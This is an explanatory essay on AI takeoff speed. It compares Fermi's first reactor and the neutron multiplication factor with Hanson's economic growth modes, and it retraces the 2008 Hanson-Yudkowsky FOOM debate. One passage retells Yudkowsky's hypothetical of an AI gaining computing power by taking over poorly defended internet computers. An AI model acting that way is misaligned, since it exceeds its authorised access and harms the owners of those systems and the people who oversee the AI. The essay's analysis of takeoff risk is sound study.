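# Nuclear chain reactions and economic growth modes as comparisons for AI takeoff

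## The question of takeoff speed and where the two comparisons came from

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers' estimates of its length range from days to decades, and most of the disagreement is about recursive self-improvement. Designing AI systems is intellectual work, and if AI systems become good at it, they can build better AI systems, which then do the work better still.

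In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued at length on a blog about AI's self-improvement loop. Yudkowsky compared AI to a nuclear pile (an early reactor) passing its critical point. Hanson compared it to the farming and industrial revolutions, each of which left the world economy growing far faster than before. Both used the word FOOM for the scenario they were debating, a very fast takeoff within one AI project.

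The fact that AI can help with AI research does not settle how fast takeoff goes. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses "recursive self-improvement" for cases where capabilities explode, cases where progress merely runs some multiple faster, and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, gives an example of how gains could fizzle out. A program that rewrites other programs to run faster is given its own source code. It might speed itself up by 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, then find nothing left to improve after a few more passes. Yampolskiy reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for systems that get better at improving themselves, which this program does not.

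Anyone preparing for advanced AI needs to know how fast takeoff is likely to be. If AI research sped up tenfold, safety researchers, company boards and legislatures would not automatically speed up with it, so, as Ord argues, the processes that create risk would probably gain on the ones that reduce it. Each new model would also be a bigger jump over the last, leaving society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A rival a few months behind the leader would be much further behind in ability. One AI system with bad goals could pass them on to every system that came after it. People could fix many problems as they showed up during a takeoff lasting decades, but in one lasting weeks they would have to rely more or less on the safeguards in place at the start.

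### Growth, thresholds and the length of a round

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. Something that doubles every two years is 4 times its starting size after four years and a bit over 1,000 times after twenty. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. In the numbers below, the first doubling takes two years for both kinds of growth. In the hyperbolic case, each later doubling takes half as long as the one before.

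| Years from start | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |

The two columns are close for the first two years, with the hyperbolic quantity slightly behind after one year. Exponential growth follows dA/dt = cA, where A is the growing quantity and c is a constant, so the amount added per year is proportional to A. The hyperbolic column follows dA/dt = cA². Starting from A = 1, its solution is A = 1/(1 − ct), and with c = ¼ the denominator reaches zero at year four.

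Ord takes the hyperbolic example from a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Human engineers were doubling computer speeds at a regular pace. Solomonoff imagined AI systems taking over that engineering while running on the computers they were speeding up. Each doubling of speed would then make the engineers twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half the time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field believes the curve would really reach infinity in year four, since a physical limit or a shortage of some input would take over first. But such a curve might still fit reality better than an exponential does for a while, across a large range of capabilities.

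Nuclear physics supplies the other two ideas that the debate needs. When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the fission releases more neutrons. Some of them split further nuclei, while others escape or are absorbed without causing a fission. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further fissions that the neutrons from one fission cause. A small difference in k can determine whether a reaction dies out or keeps growing. If a pile starts with 100 fissions and k is 0.9, the next round has 90, the one after that has 81, and the reaction dies out after about 1,000 fissions in total. This pile is subcritical. If k is exactly 1, the pile is critical and every round has 100 fissions. If k is 1.1, the pile is supercritical. It reaches nearly 12,000 fissions per round by the fiftieth round, and the number keeps growing until something lowers k.

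By extension, k for AI is the average number of further improvements that one improvement directly triggers. A subcritical loop, with k below 1, can still be valuable because it multiplies outside input by 1/(1 − k). If k were 0.5, each improvement by human researchers would lead to one more on average, and progress would run at twice its unaided pace for as long as the humans kept working. This is the middle case between an explosion and a fizzle. However, k is harder to measure for AI than for neutrons, because there is no agreed way to count improvements, which differ enormously in size.

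The value of k also doesn't include generation time, which is how long one round of the loop takes, for example from one fission to the next. At k = 1.1, the reaction doubles in a little over seven rounds. If a round lasts a tenth of a second, doubling takes less than a second. If a round lasts six months, because somebody has to design, train and test a new model, doubling takes more than three and a half years. Ord applied the term "generation time" to AI, taking it from the study of populations, epidemics and chain reactions, and he thinks models of takeoff have neglected it.

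A supercritical pile grows exponentially if k and the generation time are both fixed. Hyperbolic AI progress would therefore require more than a k above 1. The rounds would also have to get shorter, or each would have to multiply the quantity by more than the last. Ord shows that a curve can head for infinity at a finite date only if the length of the rounds shrinks towards zero.

### Turing, von Neumann and Good

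The comparison with an atomic pile is nearly as old as the idea of AI. Turing (1950), the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test for thinking machines, used it in replying to an objection from Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century writer on Charles Babbage's planned computer, that a machine can only do what people tell it to do. On that view, a person injects an idea into the machine, which responds and then goes quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing offered the pile as another simile. In a pile below critical size, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance will very likely grow until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds are subcritical, in that an idea gives rise on average to "less than one idea in reply" (k below 1). A smallish proportion are supercritical and may turn one idea into a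 whole theory. He then asked whether a machine could be made supercritical.

Turing did not answer the question, and he did not claim that the simile proved anything. He called this passage and the one after it "recitations tending to produce belief". In his version, ideas multiply inside one mind that stays the same size, and no machine redesigns itself. He came nearer to takeoff a year later, when he thought it probable that thinking machines "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012) includes that line in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*.

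The mathematician John von Neumann discussed machines that build machines in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The lectures were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), edited by Arthur Burks. Von Neumann began with two beliefs that both seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things have descendants more complex than themselves, so complexity can increase from parent to offspring. But a machine tool is more complicated than anything it makes, and in general a machine that builds another must contain a full description of the other plus the rules for building it, so complexity should decrease.

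To show that machines need not always build simpler ones, von Neumann described a design with three parts. Machine A builds whatever a coded description specifies, and machine B copies descriptions. A controller, C, makes B copy a description, makes A build from one of the copies, and attaches the remaining copy to the product. Given a description of itself, the combination reproduces by building another A + B + C with its own description attached. Given a description of A + B + C + D, where D is any further machine, it produces something with more parts than it had. Von Neumann concluded that there is a minimum number of parts, which he guessed to be in the millions, below which machines can only make simpler machines and above which they can make equally or more complex ones. He called this minimum a "critical size" and said that above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive".

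The phrase sounds like fission, and von Neumann had worked on the atomic bomb, but he does not mention atomic piles or neutrons there. He also warned that his claim would remain vague until somebody defined complication properly. His threshold concerns whether a machine can be more complex than its maker, not how fast complexity grows, since a lineage of machines could grow more complex as slowly as animals did.

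I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, was already describing in 1962 how machines might design better machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) reasoned that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then at many times the expense they could build one with that of a baby. A "further small percentage increase in cost" would get them to a baby Newton and beyond. They could then teach the machine its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. The result would be "an explosive development in science", which he defined in a note as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He guessed that this would happen in 1978, which proved wrong. An associate editor of the volume added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable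 that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them.

The famous version came three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest human being in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

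Even if each machine can design a better one, Good's argument does not show that each will improve on its predecessor by as much as the predecessor did, or in less time. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers later argued by mathematical induction from a slightly better successor to superintelligence after enough generations, but had to assume that gains in intelligence bring proportionate gains in the ability to design the next system. If that assumption fails, the sequence can level off, as it does for the program that speeds up its own code. If it holds, the machines keep getting better, but the argument still gives no dates, and the closest Good came to a number was "far faster than ever before."

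### The debate of 2008

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated takeoff speed on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for, mostly in November and December 2008. Hanson was an associate professor of economics at George Mason University and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, the non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). James Miller and Carl Shulman contributed guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and MIRI published the posts, a transcript of that debate and some later material as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). One of the later pieces is a technical report in which Yudkowsky starts from Good's paragraph and asks what growth to expect when a mind uses its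 intelligence to make itself more intelligent.

Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. It owns a set of tools that are good for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to stay hidden until it can take over most of the world's industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped to make better tools. Now and then a set of them goes through what he called a storm of mutual improvement, but these storms usually end quickly, and no more than three in history had permanently changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that a company would need something on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, then added that farming was too low a standard. The two were already disagreeing about which past events to compare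 AI with.

Yudkowsky's comparison is about a threshold. While each improvement in AI leads to fewer than one further improvement on average, progress depends on human researchers and looks steady. Once the average passes one, the process sustains itself, and the change can be abrupt even though the lead-up was gradual. A single project could cross the threshold first and leave the others behind.

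Hanson argues from precedent. The few past changes in the pace of growth came from broad innovations, and those behind farming and industry spread widely because know-how leaked. He thinks AI may well bring the next such change, and that the earlier ones are the best guide to its size and to how widely people will share in it. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later retelling on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander describes Hanson as expecting inventions to build on one another gradually over decades or centuries. That fits Hanson's view of the earlier revolutions, but it can mislead about AI, because he expected the next mode of growth to be much faster than the industrial one.

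## The chain reaction: Yudkowsky's case for a threshold

On 24 November 2008, twelve days into the debate, Yudkowsky retold the story of the first nuclear reactor in a post called *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. In 1942, physicists led by Enrico Fermi stacked layers of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Fermi calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The control rods were strips of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium foil. On 2 December, with the 57th layer in place, the team withdrew all but one of the rods, then began pulling out the last one in steps.

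At each step, the counters clicked faster and the pen on the chart climbed for a while, then levelled off. After the first step, Fermi pointed to the spot on the graph where the pen would stop, and it stopped there. At 11:30 a.m. an automatic safety rod shut the pile down while it was still short of criticality, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said, correctly, that this time the trace would not level off. k was now 1.0006, and the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes for the 28 minutes that Fermi let the pile run. Those fourteen doublings increased it by a factor of about 16,000.

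Yudkowsky wrote that students in Chicago would have been in danger if Fermi had assumed that 57 layers would behave much like 56. He had already drawn two lessons from the story in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). The first is that physicists took years to build the pile, but the reaction then ran at the speed of neutrons, so judging how fast an AI will improve by how fast AI researchers work is like judging the speed of the reaction by how long the pile took to build. The second is that the pile's behaviour changed abruptly at a threshold, even though the physicists added material slowly and steadily. The November post is mainly about the threshold.

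### Why a tiny change in k matters

Each time the rod came out a little further, Fermi's pen levelled off at a higher reading, because a subcritical pile multiplies its outside source by 1/(1 − k). If the source starts one fission every round and k = 0.9, the number of fissions stops growing at ten per round, where the tenth lost each round equals the one fission the source adds. At k = 0.99, it stops growing at 100.

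Above k = 1, each round has more fissions than the last, so the reaction never levels off. The table compares a pile just below the threshold with one just above it. In each pile, a source starts one fission per round.

| Rounds | Fissions per round, k = 0.9994 | Fissions per round, k = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 103 |
| 1,000 | 752 | 1,370 |
| 10,000 | 1,663 | about 670,000 |

The two piles look almost the same for the first hundred rounds. But the first will never get past 1,667 fissions per round, while the second has no limit until something lowers k. A small change in k matters this much only when it takes k past 1. Raising k by the same amount from 0.5 to 0.5012 would make almost no difference.

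The same arithmetic suggests that anyone measuring the pace of research could have some warning before the threshold. If AI reached k = 0.9, progress would eventually run at ten times the pace that human researchers could manage alone, even though the loop could not yet sustain itself. But a single breakthrough might raise k from 0.5 to 1.1, skipping this stage. The speedup also takes time to build up. At k = 0.9, it takes 22 rounds to get 90% of the way to the tenfold level, or eleven years if each round lasted six months. Researchers might push k past 1 long before they had seen the full effect of 0.9.

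### Cascades, cycles and insight

Yudkowsky used the pile to explain one of several ways steady effort can lead to sudden change. Another is what he called a cascade, a series of developments that each make the next one possible. Farming made trade regular, regular trade led to records of debts, and those led to writing. Farming also produced surpluses and cities, which let some people spend their lives thinking about one subject. He guessed that something similar had happened in human evolution, when getting better at modelling other people's minds led by stages to language and politics. In his account, natural selection could have kept a constant pace while this happened.

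A cycle is a much more regular process, in which the same transformation repeats and the output of each round is the input of the next. Fission is a cycle, and one fission is much like another, so a physicist can count neutrons and take an average, called k.

Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. To illustrate its absence, he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually they have so many special cases that learning to add in general would bring them no advantage. Evolution mostly works this way, by trying solutions close to the one it already has.

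A self-improving AI doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings, and Yudkowsky called the comparison with uranium inexact. Improvements are hard to count, and you can't apply the same one twice to the same line of code, so an AI would not grow along a smooth exponential at a rate that someone could calculate beforehand. Similarly, Newton could not have repeated whatever he did to get calculus and produced a calculus twice as powerful. But if improvements kept triggering other improvements with great regularity, he thought, you could take a rough view of the whole process and ask, "What is the AI's average neutron multiplication factor?"

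This caveat weakens the comparison more than Yudkowsky allowed in the post. The uranium in the pile hardly changed over the 28 minutes of Fermi's run, so k stayed the same. If an AI uses up its easiest improvements first, its k may fall as it goes. Suppose that one improvement triggers 1.5 others, that each of those triggers 1.4, and that the average keeps falling by 0.1 every round. The loop starts out supercritical, and growth looks explosive for a few rounds. But k is down to 1 by the sixth round, and the process dies out after about 27 improvements. A FOOM therefore requires the loop to stay above the threshold for long enough to matter.

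### Flatline or FOOM

Yudkowsky gave his main argument a week later, in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December), which is included in his book with Hanson. He expected that at some point an AI would take only weeks or hours to become vastly more capable than anything else around.

Yudkowsky starts with a chain of causes. Natural selection made human brains, brains made science, and science lets people design bridges, but nothing at the end of this chain redesigns the brain. Suppose instead that someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. If the AI uses the old algorithm, it can switch to the new one and will then think better about the next problem, including how to improve itself again.

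In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, posted on 5 December, he illustrated the effect of such a connection with a friend who buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. After fifty years the friend has received $25,000 in interest. If he had put every payment into more bonds at the same rate, he would have made nearly $105,000, because reinvesting the interest makes the total grow exponentially instead of linearly.

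Yudkowsky then applied this to technology, which has grown roughly exponentially while human brains stayed the same. Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is one example. He thought it would be odd if that curve kept the same shape once the improving computers were doing the research. He didn't think anyone could solve the equations for a real AI, but he expected that a chain like this, connected to itself, "should either flatline or blow up." Progress at a human pace would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and he compared hitting it to flying through a keyhole.

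The self-improving programs that existed usually stopped improving. An optimizing compiler that speeds up its own code, like the program in Yampolskiy's example, soon has nothing left to improve. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved some of the rules it used to find better rules, then stopped making progress. Yudkowsky thought both failed because they were far weaker than the people who wrote them.

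Yudkowsky's evidence that returns would not drop off came from evolution. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times, not a hundred times. Nor did it take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. If natural selection reached human intelligence without a sharp drop in returns, he saw no reason why intelligent search should meet one at that point. Hanson replied that the difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains is far from enough to show that natural selection wasn't hitting diminishing returns. Hanson seems right, because brain sizes are the result of the search and are little evidence of how much harder each step was than the one before, and there is only one such lineage to examine.

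In *Hard Takeoff* (2 December), Yudkowsky added ways for k to jump. He imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to carry out the improvements it had already identified, so its progress would be almost flat. The AI then gets ten thousand times the computing power, either by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet or by finding a legal way to rent more. This might make it only ten times as fast at improving itself, which would cut the fifty years to five. But every improvement would now run on ten thousand times as much hardware, so each would be more likely to lead to others. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile. The neutrons behave as before, but they pass through more uranium on their way out, so more of them cause a fission and k goes up.

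Yudkowsky expected another jump when an AI could do AI theory as human researchers do, which he described as being able to rewrite the field's standard textbook. He thought the real FOOM would begin at that point, though a cascade might start earlier.

Yudkowsky would not put numbers on any of this, but the next day, in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, he described two outcomes that should not happen if he was right. In the first, an AI improves itself from stupidity to the level of a very smart human and then stops. In the second, programmers push a system past that level to something mildly superhuman, with progress staying smooth and the system never understanding its own workings. His account allowed smooth progress up to average human ability, driven by researchers, although he said this would count against his view to some degree.

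### How narrow is the keyhole?

Phil Goetz, a commenter on the blog, called the keyhole the most important and controversial claim in the argument and asked for better support. He argued that knowledge feeds on itself only when it keeps spreading into new fields. Continued work on one problem, such as curing cancer or making faster chips, needs exponentially more resources just to keep up the same pace, and he thought an AI that kept trying to improve itself would be working on one problem.

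Another commenter, Michael Vassar, answered that whether returns diminish depends on what you measure. Spending on chip manufacture had grown exponentially, but the number of features on a chip had doubled faster than spending, which looks like increasing returns. If you measure how many moves ahead a chess program can search, returns on the same hardware diminish sharply. Goetz and Yudkowsky needed to agree on a unit of intelligence before they could settle whether returns to improving it diminish, and neither had one.

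Yudkowsky thought history had nearly ruled out diminishing returns of the required kind, so he asked Goetz to name some other brake. The one Yudkowsky could think of was bureaucracy, which tends to grow when times are good and holds the economy back. He didn't think a single mind would have that problem, because he blamed it on people's stupidity and conflicting incentives.

In the comments on *Hard Takeoff*, Goetz also asked how Yudkowsky could say that the takeoff might last an hour or a day but not six months if he could make no quantitative predictions. Yudkowsky replied that these were different problems, since you can estimate the size of the region an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without being able to predict exactly where it will go. He argued that just as most of the universe is much too hot or too cold for us, most possible speeds of improvement are either too slow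 for us to notice or too fast for us to follow. He therefore thought "flatline or FOOM" was a less radical prediction than it sounded.

This is a good reply if human-paced progress really is a small target, but the target's size depends on how long a round of improvement takes. Suppose human-paced progress means doubling every one to twenty years. If a round takes a day, k has to stay between about 1.0001 and 1.0019, so "keyhole" is a fair description. If a round takes six months, k can be anywhere between about 1.02 and 1.41. Goetz made a similar point when he noted that humans would do all the early work on the AI, possibly for many years, and that the AI would still depend on the human economy for a while after that, if only for parts.

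There is also a kind of growth that the choice between flatline and FOOM leaves out. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky wrote the effect of feedback as dy/dt = f(y), meaning that the speed of improvement depends on the level already reached. Suppose the speed is proportional to the square root of the level. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about 17 months and the tenth takes more than 22 years. This never blows up and never stops. It doesn't need any fine-tuning either, because every power of y between 0 and 1 gives a curve of this kind, with each doubling slower than the one before. Exponential growth at a fixed rate is the special case, where the power is exactly 1, and anything above 1 gives a hyperbolic curve. (Later models of software progress express the same dividing line through a single number, r.)

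Yudkowsky could fairly call doublings that take decades a flatline for an AI. But the early doublings would look much like ordinary technical progress, and an AI could go well beyond human ability during them. So his dichotomy depends on returns not diminishing, and a commenter who rejects his evidence from evolution has no particular reason to accept that assumption.

### Fermi's theory and Hanson's hockey sticks

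Fermi knew where the threshold was because he had a theory, as commenters on the pile story noted. One pointed out that Fermi had described a precise mechanism, stated his predictions ahead of time and confirmed them by experiment, while Yudkowsky had no mathematical or physical model that would let anyone put numbers on an AI. Another thought Hanson was more like Fermi than Yudkowsky was, since Hanson at least had an established body of theory and drew a definite prediction from it. Hanson said that models of economic growth were nowhere near as precise as the model of fission, but were "at least as well thought out and disciplined in contact with reality" as Yudkowsky's theories, and the first commenter agreed with that comparison.

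The objection is serious if the pile is meant as a forecast but weaker if it is meant as a warning, since people who can't calculate k have more to fear from the next layer than Fermi did. However, the warning applies equally to every layer. Someone without a theory would have been as nervous at layer 20 as at layer 57, and nobody in 2008 could say which layer AI had reached.

Hanson's own answer was *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, posted on 4 December. The title refers to the sales forecast in a bad business plan, which is flat at first and then shoots upwards. Hanson imagined a company that studies many models of demand for its product and finds that nearly all of them fall into two groups. In the slow group, investors lose most of their million dollars, and in the fast group they soon make billions. The company concludes that it is a great investment even if there's only a 0.1% chance that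 the fast group is right. With profits of $2 billion, for instance, that chance would be worth $2 million, twice the stake.

The sums are correct, but very few million-dollar investments have ever made billions. Explosive growth may occur in half of the models somebody can write down and still be much rarer than that in real cases. Nations and species have complicated feedback too, Hanson said, but few grow a thousandfold. He was also unimpressed by the loop itself, since ordinary economics has many such loops. A bigger population has more inventors, who make it possible to feed a bigger population. Cheaper transport allows a larger and more specialised market, which includes more specialised makers of transport.

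Yudkowsky agreed that the vast majority of AIs would not take off. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he told Hanson that a function connected to itself can "bottleneck for a billion years" if its output is flat or bounded. But Microsoft and Google grew enormously, he argued, so no universal law of diminishing returns prevents such growth. He also thought that much of what holds human economies back, such as poor incentives, regulation and the difficulty of running large organisations, would not plausibly carry over to a single mind. Hanson answered that he had never said nothing explodes, only that being able to find models with an explosion in them says little about whether one will happen. Returns can also diminish without bureaucracy, because people make the easiest improvements first.

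Given his concession about most AIs, Yudkowsky needed only one project to cross the threshold, so even a thousand programs that fizzled out like EURISKO would not refute him. They would not support him either, or show how likely a crossing is.

Hanson's economic loops seem a more awkward problem for Yudkowsky's keyhole argument. The world economy has reinvested its own output for centuries without flatlining or exploding within weeks. One reason is that people move their investment from things with poor returns to things with better ones, which evens out growth. Yudkowsky accepted that this could make an AI's progress look exponential too, "on any sufficiently short timescale", even inside a single mind. But he replied that the economic loops were of the wrong kind, because none of them changed the design of the minds doing the work. Hanson said that cheaper transport had also opened new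 feedback loops, and the two were soon arguing about which abstractions to trust when reasoning about an unprecedented event.

### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky restated his case in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the technical report at the end of the collected debate. He thought the key issue was returns on cognitive reinvestment. A mind can spend some of its thinking on getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which give it more thinking to spend. The returns are how much it gets back for what it puts in, and they may rise or fall as it continues. He proposed that people on each side of the debate write down their curves for these returns and say which curves they thought history had already ruled out. They could use evidence such as the evolution of the human brain, Moore's Law and the progress of chess programs.

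This is closer to what Goetz had asked for, which was equations with specific numbers. It can also be used to check some of what Yudkowsky said in 2008. He had guessed that ten thousand times the computing power might make an AI ten times as fast at improving itself. If that ratio held throughout, speed would rise with the fourth root of computing power. An AI that reinvested only in hardware would then take longer over each doubling than the last, so on Yudkowsky's guess a FOOM would have to come from better algorithms.

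## Growth modes: Hanson's case from farming and industry

Hanson's forecast projects what would come next if the pattern of world economic growth over the past two million years continued. It does not need a curve for returns on thinking, which Yudkowsky was still asking people to write down in 2013. Ten years before the debate, Hanson (1998), in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, told a mailing list that the world economy, which was doubling every 15 years, might switch within about fifty years to a faster mode, with a doubling time between one month and four years.

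Hanson calls each long era of roughly constant growth a growth mode. In March 2000, under the heading *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, he announced a revision of the argument and said he was basically predicting a "singularity" in the next century, meaning an overwhelming break with past trends. The following month he called this "a fantastic and radical prediction".

### A record of world output

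The full argument is in Hanson (2000), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he first wrote in 1998 and revised several times. It uses estimates of world product, the market value of everything people produce. Nobody measured world product until the last century or two, so the economic historian Brad DeLong estimated it from population. For most of history, better tools and new crops led to more people rather than richer people, and most lived close to subsistence, so population is a fair guide to output. DeLong (1998) extended the series back to one million BC, using a simple relation between population growth and output per person.

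Hanson kept DeLong's figures from 10,000 BC onwards but replaced the earlier ones, which came from a single forty-year-old source. He used newer estimates of about ten thousand people around two million BC, based on genetic evidence, and about half a million around 750,000 BC. The series has 54 points, and the oldest are rough guesses. David Roodman notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a later study for the funder Coefficient Giving, that Hanson was the first to study output rather than population over such a long span.

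### Joining one mode to the next

Hanson first described the series as a sum of exponentials, in which each mode grows at its own constant rate from the start. A fast-growing mode can therefore add little to a slow-growing economy for a long time, until it overtakes the old mode and determines the overall growth rate.

In the May 2000 version, a sum of four modes fits the data with an average error of 1.8%. The best simple hyperbola has an error of 10% and would have reached infinity in 2004. The four doubling times are 230,000 years, 860 years, 58 years and 15 years. The first two match hunting and farming, and the last matches industry. The 58-year mode, the largest from 1730 to 1903, doesn't match any familiar era. Hanson thought it appeared only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a plain sum allows.

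He therefore tried a formula in which a transition can be sudden or slow. If x is the old mode and y is the new one, the economy's output is

C = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

where the power, a, is a number that he fitted to the data. Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, and use it to describe how easily one input can replace another. If a is 1, it is the plain sum. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the growth rates of the two modes, and the weight on the new mode is yᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ). When a is large, this weight jumps from almost nothing to almost everything as y overtakes x. When a is close to zero, y can be far ahead of x while its weight is still not much above a half, so the economy speeds up very gradually.

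Hanson preferred this formula, which needs only three modes. It has as many adjustable parameters as the four-term sum, and its total squared error is 8.5% smaller. The table gives the fit from the May 2000 version, with the growth of animal brains as an earlier era for comparison.

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Doublings of output during the mode | Power (a) of the transition into it |
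|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | 16 (of brain size) | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | more than 9.2 by 2000 | 0.094 |

The power of 2.4 means farming took over quickly relative to its own growth rate. On Hanson's numbers, its weight rose from 10% to 90% in about 2,400 years, compared with about 5,800 under a plain sum. Industry's power of 0.094 means the same rise takes about 430 years, from roughly 1806 to 2234, compared with 40 under a plain sum. Hanson explains that hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other, since better farming freed workers for industry and industry's technology often improved farming.

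Hanson seems to have moved away from this contrast later. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, he expected the change from foraging to farming to have been about as smooth as the change to industry, with growth speeding up from around 100,000 years ago until around 5,000 years ago. He thought recent archaeology supported this view, though many people saw a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago.

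The date of 2020 for industry marks the point at which the new mode's contribution overtakes the old one's. In such a slow transition this happens long after the first factories, which is why the date looks far too late. Hal Finney, who commented on the March 2000 draft, was puzzled that it gave 2019. The 6.3 years is the doubling time that the economy would approach at the end of the transition. Nobody has observed growth that fast. World output was doubling about every 15 years in 2000, and Hanson inferred the 6.3 from the way growth had been speeding up.

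### How fast the next mode would be

Hanson assumed that a future transition would shorten the doubling time by a factor similar to those of past transitions. Hunting's doubling time was about 152 times shorter than that of brain growth, farming's was 246 times shorter than hunting's, and industry's is 144 times shorter than farming's. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years (329 weeks) by these three ratios gives the paper's figures of 2.1, 1.3 and 2.3 weeks for the next doubling time, apart from a little rounding. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

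Hanson illustrated this with a transition to an economy that doubles every 2.3 weeks, as gradual relative to its speed as the industrial transition was. If it first had a noticeable effect in 2041, growth that year would be only 6% faster than before, so an economy growing at 4% would grow at about 4.2%. By 2047 the economy would have grown by a larger factor than it had between two million BC and 2040.

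The method does better on the past than one might expect. Someone in 1700 who knew only the first three rows of the table could have divided farming's 909-year doubling time by the two earlier ratios and forecast a next doubling time of 6.0 or 3.7 years. The fitted value is 6.3 years and the observed one is about 15, so the forecast would have been right to within a factor of about four, at a time when world output took around a century to double. The calculation uses no information about coal, factories or science. However, Hanson fitted those three rows using data up to 2000, and a forecaster in 1700 would have needed some reason to think that brains and economies belong in the same series.

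The precision is much less impressive than it looks. Hanson treated each speed-up as an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. Even if this is right, the next speed-up has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three, because the newest of four draws is the largest or smallest half the time. If we leave out brain growth, which isn't an economy, only two past speed-ups remain, and the chance that the next one falls outside their range rises to two in three.

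The forecast also depends on the choice of formula. With the four-term sum, the next doubling time is 0.05 years (about three weeks), 0.1, 1 or 4 years, depending on which earlier transition the next one resembles. The other formula gives a couple of weeks, though the two fit the past almost equally well. The data matter too. Finney's message reproduces the March 2000 table, in which hunting had a doubling time of 130,000 years instead of 224,000. With that figure, farming speeds up growth by a factor of 143 rather than 246.

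People can use the same three eras to forecast far slower growth. Freethink's *AI can dramatically expand human agency* notes that growth was under a hundredth of a percent a year in the stone age, a fraction of a percent in the agricultural age and in single digits in the industrial age. It concludes that growth in a fourth age would reach double digits, with output doubling every few years. But this ignores the size of the earlier jumps. In Hanson's table, growth rose roughly 270-fold between hunting and farming, from about 0.0003% a year to about 0.08%, while a rise from 4% to about 20% would be only fivefold.

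The December 2000 version of the paper is a little more cautious about the evidence, though not about the speed. Its abstract says that each mode grew about a hundred times faster than its predecessor, and that this "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days, not years, might appear within a century. The ratios do seem to be weak evidence for an exact doubling time. They are better evidence for the less exact claim that past changes of mode were enormous, and that a mere doubling of the growth rate would be unusually small.

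### When it would come

Hanson estimated the date by counting doublings. If a mode lasts until output has grown by about as much as it did under some earlier mode, the doublings so far show how many are left. The May 2000 version gives these dates:

| Method | If industry lasts as long as an earlier economic mode | If it lasts as long as brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Four-term sum | 1963, 2032 or 2066 | 2162 |
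| CES, counting doublings of world output | 1976 or 1996 | 2072 |
| CES, counting doublings of the mode itself | 2067 or 2075 | 2120 |

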